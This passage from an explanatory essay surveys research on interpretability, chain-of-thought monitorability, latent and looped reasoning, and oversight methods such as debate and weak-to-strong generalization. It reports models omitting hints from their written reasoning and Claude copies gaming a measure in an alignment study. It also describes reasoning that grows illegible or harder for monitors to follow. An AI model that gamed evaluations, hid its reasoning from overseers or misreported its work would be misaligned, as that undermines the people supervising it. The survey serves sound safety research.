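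Nobody taught the network this method, and hardly anyone would add two numbers that way. Yet *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls it "completely understandable", and a student who has done some trigonometry can check it by hand. The method is built from human mathematics, and explaining it took people some work but no new mental powers. This was a favourable case, because the network was tiny and the researchers already knew everything about the task.

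Even here, researchers can easily misidentify the method a network uses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms. One alternative, nicknamed the pizza algorithm, starts by averaging the two points on the circle instead of multiplying. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the formula for the clock method explains 81 per cent of the variation in an artificial example of the pizza method. Because an account can fit very well and still describe the wrong algorithm, Claude's figures of 0.6 to 0.8 should also be treated with caution.

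### Image features that people cannot see

The best evidence for concepts foreign to humans comes from older work on the invisible changes that make image-labelling programs mislabel a picture. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these changes add real information about the wrong category, in a form people don't see. Most researchers had previously taken the errors for a kind of malfunction.

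The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (2019) began with ordinary photographs. The researchers altered each one slightly so that a trained network misclassified it, for example taking a dog for a cat, and then labelled it with the network's wrong answer. To a person, the labels looked like random mistakes. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified about 63 per cent of normal photographs correctly on a standard test with ten categories, where guessing would get 10 per cent. It must have learned from the invisible changes, because the visible contents of the pictures had nothing to do with their labels.

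Ilyas and colleagues called these patterns non-robust features and described them as "incomprehensible to humans". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts that removing them made networks harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures. Part of the networks' ability therefore depended on patterns that people do not use. In this narrow sense, the foreign-concepts premise is true of networks that were not superhuman overall.

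Later work has made the features look less mysterious. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are small patterns linked to features people recognise, while others are accidents of how the dataset was built. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that the features lose most of their usefulness in networks that learn from images in other ways, such as by filling in missing patches. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use these features from attacks that exploit a weakness in one network, as the attack on KataGo did.

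The patterns are also fragile, since a tiny change to the image removes them. According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, minds should share the information that survives disturbance and distance, so a few unshared patterns that survive neither are consistent with it. A robust and useful feature that humans do not share would be hard to reconcile with the hypothesis.

### Whether networks agree with one another

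If some concepts suit the world better than others, networks with different designs and training should arrive at similar ones. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this happens, and that their concepts become more alike as the networks become more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that one reality lies behind appearances. On this view, a network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text would both be approaching the same model of the world.

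Two networks may have different numbers of neurons, so researchers compare the relationships between items in each network rather than the activations themselves. They might take a thousand captioned photographs, give the photographs to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model's activity. If three of the ten are the same in both, that item scores 0.3. By chance, the average would be about 0.01. Other measures compare the whole table of distances between items. In model stitching, a more practical test, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and check whether the combination works.

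Huh and colleagues found that agreement between models' representations rose with capability, but between vision and language models it reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. That is far above chance but well short of a shared representation of reality. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the measurements tend to give larger networks higher scores whether or not the networks have more in common. This is partly because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Two thirty-layer networks give 900 comparisons, and the highest of 900 scores is likely to overstate the similarity. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched, and measured how high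 the scores still were.

After the correction, most of the apparent convergence on the overall arrangement of items disappeared. The networks still matched on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are. Two networks might both place a beagle next to a spaniel but differ on how far dogs are from trains. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that the correction can erase real agreement when researchers apply it to the best match over many layers. It is therefore still unclear whether networks converge on the overall arrangement.

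*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on one measure of overall similarity, untrained language models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained ones scored only 0.612. The paper concludes that the models' agreement comes largely from their shared design and data. This is good evidence against taking that measure at face value, but it weakens the findings about neighbours less, because they held up after the correction for chance.

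Part of the dispute is about what counts as "the same". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) notes that if researchers allow enough stretching and rotating, almost any two networks will match on a small sample, but if they require equal distances, networks of different sizes will hardly ever match. This helps explain how *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) can call the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and also say that nobody agrees on what the networks are converging to.

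The cognitive gap argument depends on whether networks converge with people as well as with one another. Machines could agree with one another on concepts that people lack, just as the non-robust features of one image network often fool another. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) derives a prediction that would connect the hypothesis to people. If brains share the common representation, larger and more capable models should match recordings of brain activity better than smaller ones.

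### Sorting robins and penguins

In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues compared the concepts of models and people more directly, using an old psychological test in which someone sees three objects and picks the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million such choices from language models, covering 1,854 everyday objects, and looked for the smallest set of properties that would account for them. They arrived at 66 properties, most with an obvious theme, such as being an animal or food. These resembled the properties that earlier researchers had derived from human choices, and matched patterns of activity in parts of the brain that respond to faces, bodies and places.

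Chen Shani and colleagues found a less complete match. They compared how language models represent the names of objects with how people categorised the same objects in psychology experiments from the 1970s. The models grouped the words into roughly the human categories, such as birds and furniture. But they only weakly reflected people's judgements of how typical an object is of its category, such as that a robin is a much more typical bird than a penguin. Shani and colleagues argue that models tend towards compact categories, whereas people keep useful distinctions even when these make the categories less tidy.

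These findings are compatible, because Du and colleagues studied the models' choices and Shani and colleagues studied their internal representations, mostly of single words outside any sentence. A model can give humanlike answers without representing things as humans do. It also isn't very surprising that models trained on human writing sort animals from food, since people have written about both for thousands of years. Any nonhuman concepts a model has are more likely to concern things people understand poorly, such as how proteins fold, than familiar things such as robins and sofas.

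### New words for machine concepts

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, and proposed inventing new words. Kim had also worked on the AlphaZero study with the chess grandmasters, in which the researchers warned that describing a new concept in old words makes it sound like an old one.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts containing it produce the intended kind of answer. In their demonstrations, one new word let users control the length of answers and another made the answers more varied. A person can then learn the word as children learn most words, by seeing how others use it.

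This is a sensible answer to the worry that people couldn't talk about a foreign concept. People had no word for entropy before 1865, and physics students now learn what it means from a few equations and a lot of exercises. But people already had the concepts of length and variety, so the demonstrations don't test whether people could learn a new one. People could also use a word without understanding it. Someone could discover that adding a certain word to a prompt improves a model's designs for bridges, and use it every day without knowing what it changes.

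### What the methods leave out

Most of these tools select for what people can name. Researchers count a feature as interpretable if they can see what its strongest examples have in common, and if they can't, they may blame the method. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the technique for finding word-like patterns in a model, partly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and filtering out stray words. These changes make it better at finding the ideas a model reasons with. But if a model had an idea that no word fits, its readings would probably look poor too.

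The activity that sparse autoencoders fail to capture cannot all be noise. When OpenAI researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activity with a sparse autoencoder's approximation in 2024, the model became about as bad at predicting text as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The missing part might have been concepts foreign to humans, but it might equally have been many familiar ones, like the London boroughs, each too rare for the autoencoder to pick up.

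A feature's label can also make it seem more familiar than it is. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, examined two features in Claude that both seemed to mean "green". Suppressing one changed Claude's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second was about the codes that web designers use for green. The researchers then showed Claude several groups of similar-looking features and asked which one in each group would change an answer. When Claude saw only the texts that activated each feature, it did little better than chance, giving the right one an average rank of 0.457, where 0 is perfect and guessing would give 0.5. The researchers had chosen the groups to be confusing, so labels are probably more reliable than this in general. Even so, a list of features with sensible names is weaker evidence of human-like thinking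 than it appears.

Work on image networks suggests that researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake the effects of poor tools for strange concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata re-examined InceptionV1, whose relative clarity had helped persuade Olah that concepts become clearer as networks approach human ability. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in its last layer. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design, which weak tools made look worse. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also thinks that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

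Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and The Information called the research controversial. But Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that single neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed. They found that neurons chosen for their apparent meaning could detect harmful text better than a keyword search and change a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training. If these results hold up, the networks are a good deal less alien and muddled than they once looked.

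A complete account of a frontier model would show whether any concepts foreign to humans remained, but two of the leading interpretability teams no longer have such an account as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. He attributes the change to the company's need to catch and explain misbehaviour in its present models, and doesn't say that the parts proved incomprehensible. He adds that misbehaviour is becoming harder to catch and explain by reading what the models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance,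 is much better than earlier versions at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

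## Models that reason in human language, 2022 to 2026

Language models write much of their reasoning in English or another human language before they answer, so anyone who wants to follow it can begin by reading it. Nothing in Vinge's essay suggests that he expected this. The models use our words because they learned from our writing, so they fit the separate-origin assumption very badly.

During pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its knowledge, it learns to predict each next token in trillions of tokens of text, mostly written by people. Understanding motives and alibis helps a person guess the next page of a detective novel, and forming similar concepts helps a model do the same. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal from the AI safety group Redwood Research, adopts Google DeepMind's argument that this is the main reason people can read models' reasoning.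 A model gives a word roughly its human meaning because that meaning helps it predict human text. Unlike AlphaZero, which had to work out the value of a rook for itself, a language model can learn it from what people have written about chess.

A later stage of training weakens this connection. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, with no human solution to copy, and training makes the text it wrote before a correct answer more likely. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that nearly all the training pressure on earlier language models came from data that people had written or judged. Reinforcement learning is closer to AlphaZero's self-play, except that it starts from a model that already knows human languages and ideas. A model's origin can therefore be more or less separate from ours, and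 if reinforcement learning produces concepts foreign to us, more of it should produce more of them.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still considers these models alien. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that machine intelligence "comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence", so nobody can assume that it holds human principles or extends them to new cases as a person would. This is a reasonable worry about values, since someone can understand honesty and still lie. The difference in process is weaker evidence that the models' concepts are foreign to humans, because the models learn largely from human writing.

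### When a model has to write

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed the language model PaLM a few problems with the working written out, then gave it new ones. On school arithmetic problems, its score rose from 18 to 57 per cent. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a question could produce a similar improvement. The text a model writes before its answer became known as its chain of thought. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models" that may write tens of thousands of words about one hard problem.

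Korbak and colleagues, about forty researchers from the leading AI companies and elsewhere, explain why it helps language models to write out their reasoning. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which information moves only upwards through the layers while the model processes a token. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers did. A result from the top layers can reach the bottom ones only if the model writes a token and reads it again, so the text serves as working memory for long calculations.

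Suppose a model has 60 layers, and a task has 1,000 steps that each depend on the result of the one before. If a layer can do at most one step, a single pass can do at most 60 steps. The model needs at least 17 passes, and has to write something after each of the first 16.

A model can avoid writing out intermediate steps if it uses a shortcut. Adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one at a time takes 999 additions, each depending on the last, but half of 1,000 × 1,001 gives the same total in two steps. A model can also carry out steps that don't depend on one another in the same layer. The length of a solution on paper is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model has to write it out.

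Models have quickly become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in December 2026 that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write that some of the properties they track are weakening faster than they expected.

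Pretraining teaches models to reason in human language, but better pretraining is also part of the reason they depend less on writing their reasoning out. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity, which is lower when the predictions are better. A model that gives every correct next token a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing out their steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of the same correlation.

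### What the text leaves out

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model that needs to write down its reasoning and one that merely tends to. If the model doesn't need to, the text may be an incomplete record of its reasoning. Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. One kind of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and another was an answer hidden in the question's formatting data. The researchers asked each question with and without the hint. When the hint changed the model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint.

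Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese reasoning model, 39 per cent. When the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity. Some of these longer chains contained elaborate arguments for the answer that the hint had supplied.

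These figures are low, but copying an answer takes almost no reasoning, so the model doesn't need to write about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, repeated the test later in 2025 with hints that a model could use only after a long calculation. The models then nearly always wrote the calculation down. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) found a similar difference in Gemini 2 Flash, which mentioned hints far more often when they were equations to solve than when they were bare answers. GPT-4o rarely mentioned bare answers and mentioned equations only modestly more often.

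*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reversed the procedure and planted false reasons in the chain of thought. One planted reason for leaving Einstein out of an answer was that pseudoscientists had taken up his name. Another was that Einstein was human and the model hated humans. The planted reasoning changed the models' answers, but the models did not disclose this, so the written reasoning was a better guide to the answers than the models' own accounts of them.

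*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, separately from coverage, which is whether the text includes the reasoning that leads to the answer. The hint experiments showed poor coverage, as did the earlier finding that Claude describes the school method of addition while using another. But the reason missing from the text in the hint experiments was something like "the professor said C", which anyone can understand. These experiments are a good reason not to rely on the text as a complete record, but they provide no evidence that models think in concepts people lack.

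### Odd words and mixed languages

Keeping models' reasoning legible became harder when developers relied more heavily on reinforcement learning. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without human examples to imitate. It often mixed languages within a single solution. When training R1, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

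A bilingual reader could follow much of what R1-Zero wrote, but the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 was stranger. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, published extracts from a joint study with OpenAI. They were full of ordinary words, such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "illusions", used where their usual meanings made no sense, and included phrases like "disclaim disclaim vantage". At least one odd word, "watchers", seemed to have a fairly steady meaning. The model often used it where a person might have written "the people checking this".

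Arun Jose (2025) examined fourteen reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. Except in the Claude models, reinforcement learning often made the reasoning hard for people and other AI models to read, although the final answers remained clear. The reasoning was less legible on harder questions, where a supervisor would most want to read it.

Korbak and colleagues had warned that this might happen, because a reward for correct answers does not encourage readable reasoning. Their explanation leaves open whether the strange text means anything. It might be shorthand. A model that gains from saving space might develop its own abbreviations, much as chess players write "Nf3" for "the knight moves to the square f3". If so, the text would have a definite meaning, which someone who knew the abbreviations could write out in full.

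The strange text might also be meaningless. If a model happens to write "disclaim" before several correct answers, training will make the word more likely, along with whatever produced the answers. Meaningless text can still help a model. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering, which let them solve certain problems they could not solve when they had to answer immediately. The dots carry no results from one step to the next, but each gives the network room for more calculations in parallel.

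Jose's results support both accounts. When Jose made a model continue from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, which suggests that the illegible parts helped it answer correctly. But removing those parts also leaves the model with a text unlike any it would normally write, which could lower its accuracy even if the missing parts meant nothing. And when a model tried the same question many times, its less legible attempts were no more successful than the others. If the strange text were a superior private language, those attempts should have succeeded more often.

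Third, a model could hide one line of reasoning inside a text about something else. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the company has seen no evidence of such concealment.

Some of the damage is reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about the model's output. If four answers are equally likely, a text that leaves only one possible supplies two bits of information. The method worked on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to compress it. A private code could earn the same reward, but other AI models that read the new text became better at judging what the three models were doing, so the text was evidently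 not in such a code.

### Passing on vectors instead of words

People and other models can examine the words even in garbled text. In latent reasoning, a model passes its internal numbers directly from one step to the next without writing words.

The best-known example is Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024. An ordinary model ends each pass with a vector, a list of numbers, and uses it to choose one token. This choice discards nearly all the detail in the vector. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), while a vector of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 131,072. Coconut feeds the vector itself back into the bottom layer. Hao and colleagues started with GPT-2, a small model, writing out its reasoning. During training, they replaced the written steps with vectors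 a few at a time.

Coconut scored 34 per cent on school arithmetic problems, compared with 43 per cent for the same model with written reasoning. But it scored 97 per cent, compared with 77.5, on a puzzle that requires searching through a network of invented categories. Hao and colleagues think a vector can hold several possible routes at once, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one.

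They also translated some of the vectors into words. One problem was to calculate how far someone runs in a week if they run three 60-metre sprints on each of three days. The first vector corresponded most closely to the numbers 180 and 9. A person could start by multiplying 3 by 60 to get 180, or 3 by 3 to get 9, and the vector apparently contained both of these sensible first steps.

Latent reasoning also removes the limit on how long a model can reason without writing. Redwood Research proposes measuring this by the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

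layers × (4 log₂ *h* + log₂ *n* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Here *h* is the number of values in the vector that a layer passes on, and *n* is the length of the text in tokens. A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160. The table applies the same rule to other designs of that size.

| Design | What the model carries forward | Hidden depth |
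|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | A token after every pass | 5,160 |
| All layers used twice per token | A token after every second pass | 10,320 |
| Coconut-style reasoning for 100 steps | A vector after every pass, and a token only at the end | 516,000 |

Redwood Research found no openly available model with written reasoning whose depth is above 17,000, and this depth has grown little in recent years. Developers have given models more time to reason mainly by letting them write more.

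### Does any frontier model do this?

No frontier model is publicly known to reason in vectors instead of written steps, as Coconut does. The nearest case is OpenAI's Astra. In September 2026 The Information reported that part of Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same block of layers more than once. The results of each loop go back into the block without the model writing anything (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*). According to Kahn, studies have found that looping can match a standard model's performance with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

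Some people alarmed by the report confused looping with Coconut. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, notes that looping doesn't by itself suppress the chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before each token, as extra layers would, and the model still writes and rereads its tokens. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a LessWrong post, concludes from Pachocki's statements that Astra's hidden depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which OpenAI released in 2023.

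The post expresses more concern about future models, because developers can add loops far more easily than layers. Huginn, a small research model, averaged 32 loops in training and very rarely used 64, but could make good use of 64 after training. However, Loopie, the largest published looped model, has only two loops, so it is unclear whether many loops are worth having in a large model.

Researchers disagree about how much looping contributed to the fall in Astra's monitorability. Pachocki mostly blames other changes: models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they have become better at controlling what they write, and better pretraining has made them more capable without written reasoning. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear but thinks greater depth may well have contributed significantly. The LessWrong post roughly estimates that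 having 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of the problems a model can solve silently. At that rate, doubling the depth would increase that length about sixfold, close to the jump from 6 minutes to 40 in AISI's tests, though this may be a coincidence. The post gives its estimate without much confidence and says loops probably help less than new layers. OpenAI has not said how much deeper Astra is than its immediate predecessors.

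Looping may make some of the hidden work easier to read. If a network has learned to answer after any number of loops, it must be able to turn its state after each loop into a token. One commenter on the post decoded these states in Ouro, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. For more than 95 per cent of tokens, every loop gave the same word, and where the word changed, the difference was often only in phrasing. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a thirty-hour project on Huginn, found that the decoded steps sometimes showed the model gradually refining its answer. These were informal tests on small models, and a single word per loop is much less informative than a written argument.

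### Strange notation and strange ideas

For half a century after archaeologists dug up clay tablets written in Linear B, a script of Mycenaean Greece, nobody could read them. When Michael Ventris deciphered the script in 1952, the tablets were found to be mostly inventories of sheep, oil, chariot wheels and the like. Experts can fail for decades to read a text whose content is simple.

The unreadable reasoning that researchers have decoded had ordinary content. R1-Zero's mixture of languages contained ordinary mathematics, o3's "watchers" were people checking its work, and Coconut's vector held two products from a multiplication table. These few cases come from the material that was easiest to decode, so some of the rest might be different. They still show that odd words and vectors are not good evidence of concepts that humans can't understand.

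A chain of thought could also be legible but incomprehensible. A first-year mathematics student can read every word of a research paper on perverse sheaves and have no idea what it is about. Another commenter on the Astra post fears that models that keep learning after release could quickly build up new concepts and technical languages, each resting on earlier ones. Their chain of thought might then be fluent, correctly spelled and honest, but translating it into plain English would not help people understand it.

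The student's difficulty comes from lacking several years of courses, which people can take. A model that reasons in text also has to write down at least some of the steps by which it reaches a new concept, if those steps are too long to take without writing. The written steps would give a human learner somewhere to start. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) calls it lucky that models reason in natural language at all. This most benefits people who need to learn something new from a model, but the benefit declines as models solve longer problems without writing.

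## Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, 2018 to 2026

A supervisor who cannot follow how a model reached its answer may still be able to check the answer. Factoring 8,633 by trying the prime numbers in order takes 24 divisions to reach 89, but checking that 89 and 97 are the factors takes one multiplication. On tasks like this, a supervisor can check a superhuman machine's work without sharing any of its concepts, contrary to the conclusion that humans could not supervise such a machine.

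Some answers are as hard to check as to find. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a Go move that AlphaZero recommends. Whether it is the best move depends on every reply the opponent could make, so only a player about as strong as AlphaZero can judge it. A superhuman machine's plan for an economy would probably be more like the Go move than like the factors of a large number, which are hard to find but can be checked by multiplying them.

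Irving and colleagues suggested asking a second copy of AlphaZero for its best reply to the first copy's move, then asking the first copy to answer that reply, and so on until the game ends. A novice can then count the score to see who won without understanding any of the moves.

### Two debaters and a judge

Irving and colleagues built a method called debate on this idea. Two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Developers train both models on the verdicts. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

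Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. The judge can test whether one number is prime but has no time to test a thousand. Alice has to say how many of her primes are below 500 and how many are above. Her two counts must add up to 170, but the true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of hers is false. Bob points out a false one, and she has to divide that half in the same way. After about ten rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, which the judge can test. For a trillion numbers, it would take about forty rounds.

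Irving and colleagues proved more generally that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only make quick checks could settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Real debaters are not perfect, and defending the truth may take too much computation. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) pointed out that the original method could require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponentially large number of steps. They designed versions in which the honest side can win with far fewer steps, even if the liar uses exponentially many. A liar might also give a long argument containing an error that nobody, not even the honest debater, can find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites work from 2025 on when debate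 stays reliable despite such arguments.

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the few pixels they revealed. One program, the honest one, argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. With six random pixels and no debate, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. With debate, the honest program won on 88.9 per cent of the pictures. With four pixels, the figure rose from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent. Neither program could misreport a pixel, which made the honest one's task much easier than it would be in a spoken argument.

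### Judges who had not read the story

By 2022 researchers could run such tests in ordinary language. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues let people consult an unreliable chatbot about difficult questions. The people did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, typically about 7,000 tokens long, but the judges could not. Each question had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. The debaters argued for three rounds and could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that appeared in it. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the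 wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | Correct without help | With one adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to sixteen versions of an argument and choosing the one most likely to convince a judge. This made judges less accurate when they heard a single adviser but more accurate when they heard a debate. In debates, persuasive skill evidently helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

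The verified quotations probably account for some of this success, because a debater who misreports the story risks having the opponent quote the relevant line. Many important questions, however, have no agreed text to quote. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates between people did not help judges with limited time to answer reading-comprehension questions.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that the truth has much advantage with human judges. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people were unsure of an answer, language models could persuade them of a falsehood as easily as of the truth. Models were relatively less successful at arguing for a falsehood only when people were already confident of the truth. Like those who questioned Khan's single adviser, these people talked to only one persuader, so the finding partly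 supports providing an opponent to argue against the persuader.

Giving an AI an opponent in debate may not be enough for people to supervise it, though. Irving and colleagues had warned that people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates that vary the style of argument but keep the facts and evidence fixed, and it concludes that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

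*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a company would have to show before it could rely on debate to stop an AI system from sabotaging the research it does. The system must have become good at debating, and this must mean that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest in use, and its work must be able to tolerate some errors. That last condition is demanding, since even Khan's human judges were wrong 12 per cent of the time.

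### Weak teachers and strong students

Debate tries to improve the supervisor's judgements. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how well a strong model could learn from judgements that remain poor. At OpenAI, they trained a small model on a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. They scored the result as

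share of gap recovered = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model).

If the weak teacher scores 60 per cent, its student 75, and a student trained on correct answers 90, the share of the gap recovered is 15/30, or half.

A student model can outdo its teacher because it already knows a great deal from pretraining. Suppose the teacher sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and gets a quarter of them wrong. A student trained on those labels may work out that they are about whether the reviewer liked the film, which it can judge better than the teacher. So the teacher only has to indicate a concept the student already has, and doesn't need to understand anything else the student knows.

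The results varied greatly with the task.

| Task | Share recovered by simple training | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | About half, when a model at the level of GPT-2 taught GPT-4 | Nearly 80%, when training also encouraged the student to trust its own confident answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, above 40% when the gap was small | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels up in small steps |
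| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | Roughly 10 to 20 points more, after extra training on the answers without the ratings |

The method did worst at predicting people's preferences, which was the task closest to real supervision because companies use models that make such predictions to train their chatbots. With the same teacher, stronger students recovered a larger share of the gap on language tasks but a smaller share in chess, which makes it hard to guess what a superhuman student would do.

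The student may also learn to predict what its teacher would say, mistakes included, like the human simulator in the story of the diamond and the vault. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones. But Burns and colleagues warn that this may be misleading, because a model trained on billions of pages of human writing will be much better at predicting human mistakes than their students were at predicting a small model's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory that the student should not train too long on weak labels. Burns and colleagues had already found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through all the labels once.

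In Anthropic's 2026 study *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Claude looked for better methods. Two human researchers first spent seven days on the most promising known methods, using small open models, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the copies gamed the measure in ways the researchers had not expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

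The researchers could score Claude's methods because they had the correct answers. Nobody could calculate the share recovered by a superhuman student on questions no human can answer.

### Solutions that people can check

A supervisor could also ask the stronger model to make its work easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this request, rewarding it only for correct answers to school arithmetic problems. Its answers improved, but its written solutions became largely unintelligible. People with 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had with solutions the model wrote before this training, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). The problems were simple, such as working out the age of Shawna's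 father, so the solutions must have been hard to follow because of how the model wrote them.

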